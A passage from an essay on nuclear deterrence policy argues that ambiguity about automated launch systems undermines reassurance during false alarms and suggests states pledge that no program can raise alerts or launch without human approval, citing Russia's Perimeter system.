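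A state with visibly secure forces gains less from ambiguity, because its rival already expects retaliation. Ambiguity also makes the state's reassurances harder to believe. During a false alarm, B might urgently need to convince A that people were in charge of B's missiles, and A would have less reason to believe it if B had refused for years to say whether machines could launch them.

B could keep some of the deterrent effect by being ambiguous only about retaliation. It could promise that no program will start a nuclear war, raise an alert or disperse launchers without a person's approval, while refusing to say how it would retaliate if its leaders were dead. A could not fully verify the promise, but it would at least know that B regarded an automatic alert as unacceptable, and B's officers would have a rule to cite if someone proposed one. Russia, for example, could confirm that Perimeter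 still requires evidence of nuclear explosions and a crew in the bunker, without revealing the bunker's location.
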